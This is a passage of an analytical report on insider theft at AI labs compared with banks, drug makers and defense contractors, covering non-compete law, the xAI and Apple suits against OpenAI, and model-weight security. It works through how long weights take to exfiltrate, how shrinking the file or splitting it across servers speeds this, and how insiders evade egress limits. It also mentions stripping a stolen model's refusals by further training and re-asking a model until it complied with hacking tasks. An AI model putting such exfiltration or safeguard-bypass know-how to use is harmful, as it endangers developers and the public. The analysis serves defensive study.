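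Wang, Korbak and Balesni probably count as safety staff under SB 53, but the law would not normally protect a disclosure to METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. A federal rule that protects people who reveal trade secrets while reporting a crime would not normally cover such a disclosure either, because it applies only to confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers.

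Korbak's warnings inside the company are a better basis for a claim, but he would first have to show that they met SB 53's standard. A gradual loss of the ability to monitor agents could be very serious without being the "specific and substantial" danger that the law requires. If a court found that the warnings were protected and had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

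The gap matters because private organizations such as METR have much of the expertise needed to judge this kind of evidence. A drug-safety complaint can go to government inspectors who know how a factory should work, but the law may not protect a researcher who reports worries about a model's hidden reasoning to the people best able to understand the problem. Adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients would help, provided they had to keep trade secrets confidential and accepted only material relevant to the danger.

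A lab's security also depends on employees being willing to speak. Tips started the inquiry at Genentech and led Google to Ding's earlier uploads. Staff who think they could be fired for a conversation about safety may also hesitate to report a colleague. Clear written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would reduce that fear and make real misconduct easier to prove.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study or test AI systems, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information from published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,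 Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI against careless quotation but don't address what an employee may safely tell Apollo.

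## How easily staff move to rivals

Many of the insiders in the earlier cases copied files while arranging to work elsewhere. Aleynikov and Agrawal had offers from competing trading firms, and Ding was setting up his own company. Employers in finance, pharmaceuticals and defense have several ways to slow such moves. The best known are the non-compete, a contract term that bars a former employee from joining a rival for a set time, and garden leave, a paid notice period in which a departing employee does no work and cannot start at a rival. Most American AI labs are in California, where courts will not enforce an ordinary employee's non-compete.

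### Paid leave, contracts and clearances

Trading firms rely heavily on paid waiting periods. A trader who resigns often stays on the payroll for several months, and sometimes for more than a year, while the firm cuts off his access and changes the strategies he knew. The delay is worth paying for because trading secrets lose their value quickly. New York judges are also more willing to enforce a restriction when the employee is paid during it. They ask whether the restriction goes further than the employer's legitimate interests require, causes the employee undue hardship, or harms the public. New York's legislature passed a near-total ban on non-competes in 2023, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it after Wall Street firms lobbied against it.

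Drug companies commonly use non-competes for scientists and managers. Massachusetts, the center of American biotechnology, limits them to 12 months and requires employers to pay at least half the person's salary during that time or offer some other agreed benefit. The limit rises to two years if the employee has unlawfully taken the employer's property.

In some states a company can also ask a court to delay an employee's move to a rival even without a non-compete. It argues "inevitable disclosure," meaning that the new job is so similar to the old one that the person could not do it without using the old employer's secrets. In the leading case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. In late 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which made the rival sports drink Gatorade. PepsiCo did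 not accuse him of taking files, but a federal judge barred him from starting until May 1995. An appeals court upheld the order, partly because Redmond had misled PepsiCo about his plans. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-compete, and the order had much the same effect as one.

Courts that accept the argument do not always stop the move. In 1996 a federal judge in North Carolina let a former Merck marketing manager join Glaxo, but barred him from discussing confidential plans for Merck's competing heartburn drug. An order like this is easier on the employee than a ban, but Merck would have had trouble checking whether he obeyed it.

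In defense contracting, security clearances limit where staff go more than how often they move. An engineer with a clearance can move to another cleared contractor fairly easily, because the government will usually accept her existing clearance. If she leaves cleared work altogether, she normally has two years to return before she must go through the whole clearance process again. She therefore has good reason to stay within a small group of employers that the same government supervises.

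Some contractors allegedly tried to restrict movement further. In 2021 the Justice Department charged a former manager at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and five executives at its engineering suppliers with agreeing not to hire one another's staff. A judge acquitted all six in 2023 because the alleged agreement had so many exceptions that engineers kept changing employers.

### Non-compete law in 2026

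California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Since 2024, state law has also voided them regardless of where the employee signed and barred employers from including them in contracts. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a lab that buys a start-up may be able to hold the start-up's founders to a non-compete.

Technology companies have looked for other ways to keep staff from moving to rivals. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe were among the companies that had agreements not to recruit from one another until the Justice Department intervened in 2010. Those four later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

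California courts also reject inevitable disclosure. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of law firm posts, traces this to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), where the court reasoned that accepting the argument would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. In California, the owner of a secret must prove that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it, and showing that a former employee still possesses it is not enough.

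The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to extend a rule like California's to the whole country. In April 2024 it voted to ban nearly all non-competes, which it estimated bound about 30 million American workers. A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban that August, before it took effect, and in September 2025 the commission dropped its appeal. The FTC can still challenge individual agreements, but state law decides most cases.

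Florida moved in the opposite direction in July 2025. Its new law allows non-competes of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county, and requires judges to presume that these agreements are enforceable. A company that wants to avoid California's rules could hire researchers in Florida, although it might struggle to persuade them to sign.

| Place | Longest non-compete for a well-paid researcher | Pay during the restriction |
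|---|---|---|
| California | None | Does not apply |
| Massachusetts | 12 months, or 24 after a theft | Half of salary or another agreed benefit |
| New York | No fixed limit, but it must be reasonable | Not required, but helps in court |
| Florida | Four years | Required only for garden leave |
| England | No fixed limit, but it must be reasonable | Not required, though employers often pay |

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, used non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff and paid them while they waited. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week, desperate to get out of these terms. Google said it used non-competes selectively. DeepMind staff in California could have left for the same competitors immediately.

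The British government may shorten these waits. In 2023 it announced a plan to cap non-competes at three months but did not legislate. In November 2025 a new government published a working paper, open for comment until February 2026, whose options included a cap, a complete ban, and a ban for people below a certain salary. A ban only for lower-paid staff would make little difference to DeepMind, while a three-month cap would shorten its non-competes by up to nine months. Until Parliament acts, English judges will decide whether each restriction is reasonable.

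### How long AI researchers stay

The best-known figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles and similar records. Its *State of Talent Report* (2025) estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also calculated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

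If people left at a steady rate over the two years, Anthropic lost about 11% of them each year and OpenAI about 18%. A lab with 1,000 technical staff would lose 110 people a year at Anthropic's rate and 180 at OpenAI's, which is roughly one every two days at the higher rate. Few of them would steal anything, but the lab has to end each person's access properly and decide whether to check what they copied.

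The figures are only a rough guide because public profiles can be out of date, the labs were growing fast, and SignalFire did not separate researchers who knew the most valuable methods from everyone else. They also compare technology companies only with one another, so they aren't evidence that AI researchers change jobs more often than traders do. They predate the recruiting of summer 2025, when Meta offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million.

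Some staff return to the lab they left. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in September 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In January 2026 he returned to OpenAI with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the hires had been "in the works for several weeks." Murati said her company had parted ways with Zoph. People who leave and return carry each lab's ideas to the other, even if they never copy a file. A start-up can do little about this, since it may not know which of its staff are negotiating with a rival.

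Founders also leave AI labs. By June 2026, all 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had left, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). xAI has also brought the most important lawsuits so far over staff moves between AI labs.

### xAI against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers, had accepted a job at OpenAI by 1 August 2025. xAI sued him on 28 August, alleging that he copied its entire source code to a personal cloud account. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that he allegedly resigned three days after selling about $7 million of his shares. xAI says Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. Li has denied wrongdoing.

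xAI's *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for trade secret theft, breach of contract, fraud and violation of California's computer-access law. The contract claim matters because California enforces confidentiality agreements even though it does not enforce non-competes.

Five days after the suit began, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order requiring Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and delete xAI's files. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The order kept him out of a job, as a non-compete would have, but for a reason that California accepts. It restricted him because of the files he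 allegedly held, and he could end the restriction by giving them up.

Li had a reason not to cooperate fully, because he was under criminal investigation and a list of every place where he had stored xAI's code could have helped prosecutors. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room and seized phones and computers. Li invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Lin ruled that he had to appear for questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. The suit was still active in June 2026. OpenAI had withdrawn its offer, and Li never worked there.

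### xAI against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited eight xAI employees as part of a plan to obtain secrets. One of them, an engineer, allegedly sent source code to his own device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer, about a month before he started there. OpenAI said he had deleted the material before joining.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), Lin set out two ways a lab could be responsible for what its recruits take. OpenAI would be directly liable if it had acquired, disclosed or used the secrets itself, or had encouraged the employees to steal them. It could also be liable for its employees' actions if they had used the secrets in their work for OpenAI.

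Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. OpenAI's recruiter had exchanged Signal messages with Li, one of the engineers, and replied "nw!" to something he wrote around the time of one download, but nobody knew what he had written. A second engineer had allegedly taken code, but xAI offered no facts suggesting he used it at OpenAI. Lin thought that holding OpenAI responsible without such facts would come within "a hair's breadth" of punishing a company for mere possession.

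xAI's lawyers had argued that they could not get evidence of OpenAI's role until the court let them demand documents, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. They asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

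The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he revealed how it trained Grok 4 and that one slide included the word "confidential." To show that OpenAI knew it was receiving a secret, xAI had to assume that Li displayed the slide or read it aloud, that the engineers took the word to refer to xAI's information rather than the recruiting talks, and that they understood the material to be a trade secret. Lin found an innocent explanation for each of these points. She also held that a company does not "acquire" a secret just by listening to a candidate who volunteers it, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a lawyer's comparison of the xAI and Apple suits.

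The judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for good on 15 June 2026, writing that employers would otherwise risk a lawsuit whenever they asked candidates about past work. On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

The decision is a sensible hiring rule, because a lab that was liable for everything in a recruit's cloud account would stop recruiting from competitors. But it leaves the lab that lost the secrets in a weak position. Beck Reed Riden points out that the restraining order against Li weakened xAI's position further. The order protected xAI's code by keeping him out of OpenAI, but it also left xAI no chance of showing that he had used the code there.

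Even with a stronger complaint, a lab would struggle to prove that a rival had used its trade secrets. When a self-driving car company called WeRide sued its former chief executive, it persuaded a judge in 2019 that his new company could not have developed its technology independently in ten weeks. The new company's cars also had their radar in the same unusual position as WeRide's. Language models provide fewer such clues. Rival labs constantly release improved models, and nobody can tell from a model's weights which training code produced them. The best evidence is in the rival's records, which the plaintiff can demand only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

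Trade secret owners sometimes win preliminary injunctions. In April 2026, a federal judge in California barred a company that provides data services to AI developers from using or destroying information it allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

### Apple against OpenAI

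Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's second defeat. The dispute is about consumer devices, which OpenAI plans to sell, rather than AI models. Apple alleges much more active conduct by OpenAI than xAI did. It says Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who became OpenAI's head of hardware, asked candidates to bring components to interviews and told one to "bring some parts" she had worked on. Apple also alleges that OpenAI got a supplier to use an Apple metal-finishing technique by leading it to believe that Apple had agreed.

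Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI and that Apple does not claim that hiring them was unlawful. OpenAI denies the allegations in Apple's lawsuit and describes it as an attempt to stop staff from leaving.

According to MacRumors' *Apple Sues OpenAI for Stealing Trade Secrets to Build AI Hardware* (2026), Apple alleges that Tan told recruits not to tell Apple about their new jobs, so that they could stay there as long as possible. He and his colleagues allegedly also gave them an internal Apple document on security procedures for departing employees. Apple says another engineer, Chang Liu, kept a company laptop after he left, found that he could still reach Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential documents while working for OpenAI. If so, Apple failed to close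 his access on his last day, which is one of the simplest steps in handling a departure.

Apple has already obtained more than xAI did. A judge has ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Apple had wanted a broader search, but its lawyer accepted that the search would concern only "a few bad apples," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. No court has decided whether anyone stole trade secrets.

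Hours before that hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an employee who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. Apple replied that it has policies against using information from former employers. Both companies' accusations are unproven, but they show that a company that recruits heavily from competitors is also exposed to leaks when those recruits go back.

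### Would slower departures help?

One argument for slowing moves to rivals is that more departures create more opportunities for theft. CERT's researchers found that most insiders in their intellectual-property cases had stolen at least some of the material within about a month of resigning. Staff can also take methods to a new employer without having to steal anything, as the Jane Street dispute showed, and a lab that hires several members of one team may be able to reconstruct most of what the team knew.

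But the same movement may have made the industry possible. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that Silicon Valley overtook the cluster of computer companies along Route 128, near Boston, because Massachusetts enforced non-competes while California did not, so Californian engineers could carry what they knew to new firms. Each company lost some secrets but could also hire people who knew its competitors' methods. Gilson's explanation is plausible, but the two regions differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one law.

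Better evidence comes from Michigan, where a 1985 antitrust law also repealed the state's old ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) used patent records to follow inventors between employers, and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes. Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The effect was larger for people with narrow technical specialties, who resemble many AI researchers.

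That study measured job moves but not inventions. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, 2023) found that states that made non-competes easier to enforce produced 16% to 19% fewer patents over the next ten years, weighting each patent by how often others cited it. But the economist Jessica Jeffers found that existing knowledge-intensive firms invested more when the law made it harder for their staff to leave, although fewer new firms started. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation in AI, because labs keep many of their best methods secret.

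For AI labs, the benefit these studies describe is also part of the danger. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, or who worries about dangerous capabilities spreading to careless developers, may regard faster innovation as harmful. A government official who wants to stay ahead of China could welcome movement between American labs but fear movement abroad. A non-compete does little to stop staff from moving abroad, because an American court order is hard to enforce there.

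Being able to leave can also reduce insider risk. The US Secret Service and CERT studied 49 cases of computer sabotage in 2005 and found that 92% followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. This evidence is indirect, because contracts had not kept most of the saboteurs from leaving. Still, a lab has little to gain from keeping an angry administrator on staff, or from making a researcher who objects to its safety policies choose between silence and a year without work. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI after disagreements of this kind and were able to start a competitor at once.

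A waiting period works best on knowledge in people's heads. The pricing plans Redmond knew were nearly out of date by the time he could start at Quaker, and an AI researcher who waits six months before joining a rival will know less about her old lab's current work. She may also forget details, but she will remember a simple idea, and the waiting period does not prevent her from explaining it to a friend.

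Paid leave doesn't stop people from using files they have already copied. Agrawal spent months on paid leave from Société Générale with thousands of pages of its code in his apartment, and he used the time to describe the system to Tower's programmers. A long wait could even encourage people to hide where they are going, or to copy files before they resign because they expect to forget things. For files, a better condition may be the one in Li's restraining order, which tied his return to work to proof of deletion instead of a date.

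A California lab can't make departing staff wait before joining a rival, but it can pay them to wait voluntarily. That would probably work best with researchers who want a rest anyway, and least well with those whose new employer is offering them a lot of money to start immediately.

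## Size, usability and lifespan of what can be stolen

A waiting period cannot undo a copy that a departing employee has already made. The harm depends on what the copy contains, and insiders in the earlier cases took everything from a few megabytes of code to 300,000 pages of paper. These thefts can be compared by the size of the stolen material, what it cost to create, how much work the thief has to do before using it, and how long it keeps its value. Model weights are by far the largest of these assets, which mostly helps the lab that owns them.

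### Five kinds of asset

Most of the figures in this table come from the cases of Sergey Aleynikov at Goldman Sachs, Xanthe Lam at Genentech, Greg Chung at Boeing and Peter Williams at Trenchant. No comparable court case involves model weights, so the table uses the size of Mistral Large 4, which anyone has been able to download since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

| Asset | Size | Cost to create | Work left for the thief | Time until the value is gone |
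|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading code (Goldman) | Under 20 megabytes | Up to $10 million and two years of a rival's time | Months of programming | Weeks or months for a strategy, years for the software around it |
| Drug process files (Genentech) | Thousands of documents | At least $120 million for four drugs | Years of cell work, trials and approvals | More than 15 years for Rituxan |
| Aerospace drawings (Boeing) | 300,000 pages, or about 15 gigabytes if scanned | Nearly $50 million for one piece of launch pad equipment | Years of manufacturing and testing | Decades |
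| Exploits (Trenchant) | Eight tools on a portable drive | $10,000 to $2.5 million each to buy | Almost none | Until the software's maker fixes the flaw and users update |
| Model weights | About 1 terabyte for Mistral Large 4 | $78 million for GPT-4, nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra | Little, for someone with chips and engineers | About four months for a competitor, possibly much longer for a dangerous use |

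The 15-gigabyte figure is based on 50 kilobytes per scanned page. The exploit prices come from RAND, which also cites an earlier study that found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it too. A stolen exploit may not stay secret that long, because each additional user makes discovery more likely. Trading secrets vary in how long they stay useful. Jane Street's profits fell within weeks of a competitor's arrival, but Goldman was still running a descendant of software it had bought ten years earlier.

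These costs are not strictly comparable because they mix a rival's estimated savings, development budgets, market prices and training bills. They also don't show what the owner loses. In the GSK prosecution, a judge put the company's loss at zero. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that stealing weights lets a thief skip the cost of the chips, data and methods behind them. A drug company's process files offer a similarly large saving. GPT-4 cost less to train than Genentech spent on technical development of its four drugs. Nevo warned that training costs were rising quickly, however, so newer models have probably cost more.

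Model weights differ from the other targets in how little they are worth per byte. If Aleynikov's code was worth $10 million to a competitor, it was worth about 50 cents a byte. If GPT-4's weights take up two terabytes, they cost about four thousandths of a cent per byte. A thief who wants GPT-4 therefore has to move far more data than Aleynikov did. He also has to get nearly all of it, because a model with half its weights missing does not work, whereas half of Chung's papers would still have been useful.

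### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Mistral (2026) counts 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, in Large 4. If each one takes up a byte, the file is about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of a connection gives the time needed to send a copy:

*8.4 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second = 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours*

*8.4 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits a second = 840,000 seconds, or about 9.7 days*

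Developers often use two bytes per weight, which doubles these times. A thief can halve them instead, to 1.2 hours and 4.9 days, by rounding each weight to half a byte before sending it. This makes the model somewhat worse, but a lab should plan for the smaller file.

At 10 megabits a second, Aleynikov's code would have left Goldman in 16 seconds, and a scan of all Chung's papers would have left Boeing in a little over three hours. To make Aleynikov's upload take 9.7 days, Goldman would have had to slow its whole connection to about 190 bits, or 24 characters of text, a second, and no bank could work at that speed. Limits on outgoing data (egress limits) therefore help protect model weights but not a few megabytes of code.

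A lab can live with such limits because a server running a language model sends out little data. Its answers are text, at roughly four bytes per token. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second would send 40,000 bytes a second, and at that rate copying out Large 4's weights would take about ten months. Engineers could set the limit just above this rate without slowing any customer's answer. But a lab runs a popular model on many servers at once, and a thief who took a different piece of the file from each of 100 servers would finish in about three days. The lab therefore has to limit total outgoing traffic as well as the traffic from each server.

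Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to weights. The company's systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and did not publish the rate. It expects eventually to make them so low that a thief who had taken over much of its network would still find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which has helped it detect other problems.

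Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at skilled attackers who do not work for governments, and it listed protection against more sophisticated insiders as something it still had to improve. In its longer report on the measures, it conceded that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect."

RAND interviewed 32 specialists and described a "heated debate" about how useful egress limits are. Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought a lab could apply them with little effect on legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would seriously damage that work. The two groups may have been thinking of different machines. A low limit would have little effect on a server that sends only text to customers, but it could stop work on a research cluster that sends test results, data sets and partly trained models.

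An insider can also get around a limit on data transfers in ways an outside hacker can't. Labs have to exempt legitimate transfers of weights, such as those to another data center. Someone who can approve or schedule these transfers could add his own destination, which is a good reason to require a second person's consent. A portable drive, like the one Williams used at Trenchant, avoids the network. RAND's strictest security level would keep even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

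Finally, a limit on transfer speed only gives the lab time to react. Goldman took about three weeks to notice Aleynikov's upload. To make copying Large 4 take that long, at one byte per parameter, the lab would have to limit the thief to about 4.6 megabits a second. Google recorded Ding's uploads for a year without acting on them, and no practical limit would slow a theft enough to make up for a delay that long.

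### What a thief still needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory. Every example in the documentation for Large 4 uses eight graphics chips, according to news.at, so each chip would hold about 131 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Large 4 needs little arithmetic for its size because it is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into smaller parts and uses only a few at a time. For each token, it uses about 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters, or 5%.

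Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. A thief would need only about eight to run a model like this for a small team. Selling it to millions of people would take many more, along with software to divide the work among the chips. The documents that Ding copied from Google described that kind of infrastructure.

Software is a smaller obstacle. Free programs can run most open models, but a closed lab may use an unusual architecture that these programs don't support. Nevo said that an expert can't always work out the whole architecture from the weights. An insider could avoid this problem by also taking the lab's serving code, which might be small enough to fit under an egress limit. A lab that protects its weights with such a limit should therefore guard the serving code by other means.

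Nevo called these remaining requirements "small potatoes" next to the cost of producing the weights, and newer prices support him. RAND's 2024 estimate for running a frontier model comes to less than $5 per million tokens. Mistral now charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, and a company is unlikely to sell far below cost for long.

Harmful uses can be cheap too. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), an attempt cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

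Once someone else has the weights, the developer can no longer see what people do with that copy of the model, block a user, improve its safeguards or withdraw it from service. AISI lists these as the controls a developer permanently gives up when it publishes weights, and theft has the same effect on the stolen copy. The stolen model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but they offer little protection. A thief can remove them with some further training, as users of Meta's leaked Llama model showed in 2023. Sometimes repeating a request is enough. When the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the researchers asked again until it complied.

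Someone who steals a model does not get the developer's later improvements, or the search tools and other software that surround it in a commercial product. Their absence would matter more to a competitor than to a government that wanted the model for one purpose.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Weights are worth stealing only while they are better than what the thief could get legally. The most useful comparison is with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

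For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open model's combined score on many tests and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. This rule is generous, and requiring the open model to have the higher score would lengthen the lag to six months. Epoch adds that the real gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed labs do not release all their best models.

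For hacking skills, the lag is similar or slightly longer:

| Source | Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models available 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

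CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, but well behind the strongest American models available by then. AISI's earlier internal tests had put the lag for open models from 2025 at 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking may be shrinking. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

If free models catch up with a new model in about four months, a competitor that stole the model on the day of its release and spent a month setting up a service would have about three months before its customers could get something similar elsewhere. A model stolen before its release would stay valuable for longer. A very low egress limit can use up this time even if nobody detects the theft. At 0.8 megabits a second, copying Large 4 would take four months, by which point a free model might be about as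 good.

Rodriguez, who interviewed Nevo, asked whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one less valuable. Nevo said it depended on what the thief wanted. In competition between countries, newer models matter, though he thought a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more worried that somebody would use a model "to do something terrible," in which case it would hardly matter that the lab had built a better one a few months later.

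The claim about years looks too strong now that a country can download an open model only months behind the best. It could still be right if one lab made a sudden advance that others could not match. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat them on the same schedule.

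Nevo's point about dangerous uses is stronger, though the short lag weakens it too. If an open model will have the same ability within seven months, the theft brings the danger forward by up to seven months rather than creating a new one. But the theft also takes away time that defenders could use. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

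How long stolen weights stay dangerous depends largely on what the developers of open models choose to publish. Mistral released Large 4 after acknowledging that it could make real cyberattacks easier, so for hacking, the time open models take to catch up is probably a fair guide. Developers might be more reluctant to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger that most concerned Nevo. He said in 2024 that it was unclear whether language models could yet make a decisive difference there. If one could, and nobody published an equivalent, a stolen copy might be the only one outside its developer's control. That copy would stay dangerous as it aged, because its instructions would work as well in five years as on the first day.

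The need for expensive chips also declines over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of the best models within a year. A criminal who cannot run a stolen frontier model today might therefore be able to run a comparable model a year later without stealing one.

Training methods can outlast any single model, because a lab replaces its weights with each new generation but may keep using a good method. If a method cut the cost of training by a fifth, it would save $40 million on a run as expensive as Gemini Ultra's, and the thief would save a similar share on every later run. This advantage ends when the method becomes public or competitors discover it. Open models lag closed ones only briefly, which suggests that many useful methods spread quickly, although open developers may also catch up by training on the answers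 of closed models. A lab that protects its weights but leaves its methods in shared documents may be exposing the secret that would stay useful to a competitor for longer.

### Unusual or merely extreme

Model weights are extremely large, but something else in the table comes close to them on each of the other measures. Drug processes can cost as much to develop, exploits are as ready to use, and a trading strategy can lose its value faster. Exploits are the closest match overall, and like weights, they still work after passing from their owner to a stranger.

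Weights are unusual mainly because a stolen model can produce further assets. Williams's buyer got eight tools but no way to make more. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 per release, after the fixes became public but before users received the update. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so this does not require stealing weights. But a thief with a more capable closed model could keep making new exploits after software makers had fixed the old ones, without a developer monitoring its use.

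## Who is allowed to see what

Insiders can take only the information they have access to. Yu Xue sent her partners documents about GSK drugs she was not working on, and Samarth Agrawal printed code that a colleague had put in his folder by mistake. Companies in all four sectors give each employee access to only some of their secrets to limit such losses, but an access rule that suits an aircraft program can slow down a research group.

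### How the older sectors divide access

A security clearance makes people eligible to see classified information, but they may see a particular piece of it only if their official work requires it, a condition called need-to-know. Whoever holds the information decides whether someone needs it, so the rule depends on thousands of small decisions by people who may not want to offend a colleague.

For especially sensitive projects, the US government sets up special access programs, each with its own list of approved people. The head of a department can create one only after finding that the ordinary rules would not protect the information well enough, and must keep the list reasonably short. The government keeps the existence of some of these programs secret. Staff discuss the most sensitive material in rooms built to block eavesdropping, and leave their phones outside.

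Splitting a secret among groups so that no single group holds all of it is called compartmentalization. It can hurt the agencies that use it. The 9/11 Commission found that intelligence agencies had failed to pool what they knew, and urged them to share more. But in 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used a widely shared network to copy about 250,000 diplomatic cables from embassies around the world, and gave them to WikiLeaks.

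Banks divide access mainly to prevent insider trading. A banker who advises on a takeover knows something that a trader in the same building could profit from illegally. Information barriers put the two on separate floors and file systems, and a compliance team keeps a list of companies whose shares staff may not trade. If the banker needs the trader's opinion, compliance records that the trader has "crossed the wall," and the trader stops trading those shares until the news is public. These barriers protect clients and investors more than the bank. They would not have stopped Sergey Aleynikov from taking code from Goldman Sachs, because his job required access to it.

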